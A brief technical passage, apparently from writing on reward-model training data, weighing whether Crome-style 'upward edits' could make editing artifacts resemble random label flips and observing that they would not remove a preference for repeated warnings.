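Another option is to add upward edits like Crome's, which help cancel traces of editing. The errors would then more closely resemble the random flips that most of these losses assume. Upward edits would not cancel a preference for repetition, because a generator that tries to improve an answer by adding a second warning also puts the repeated warning on the chosen side.
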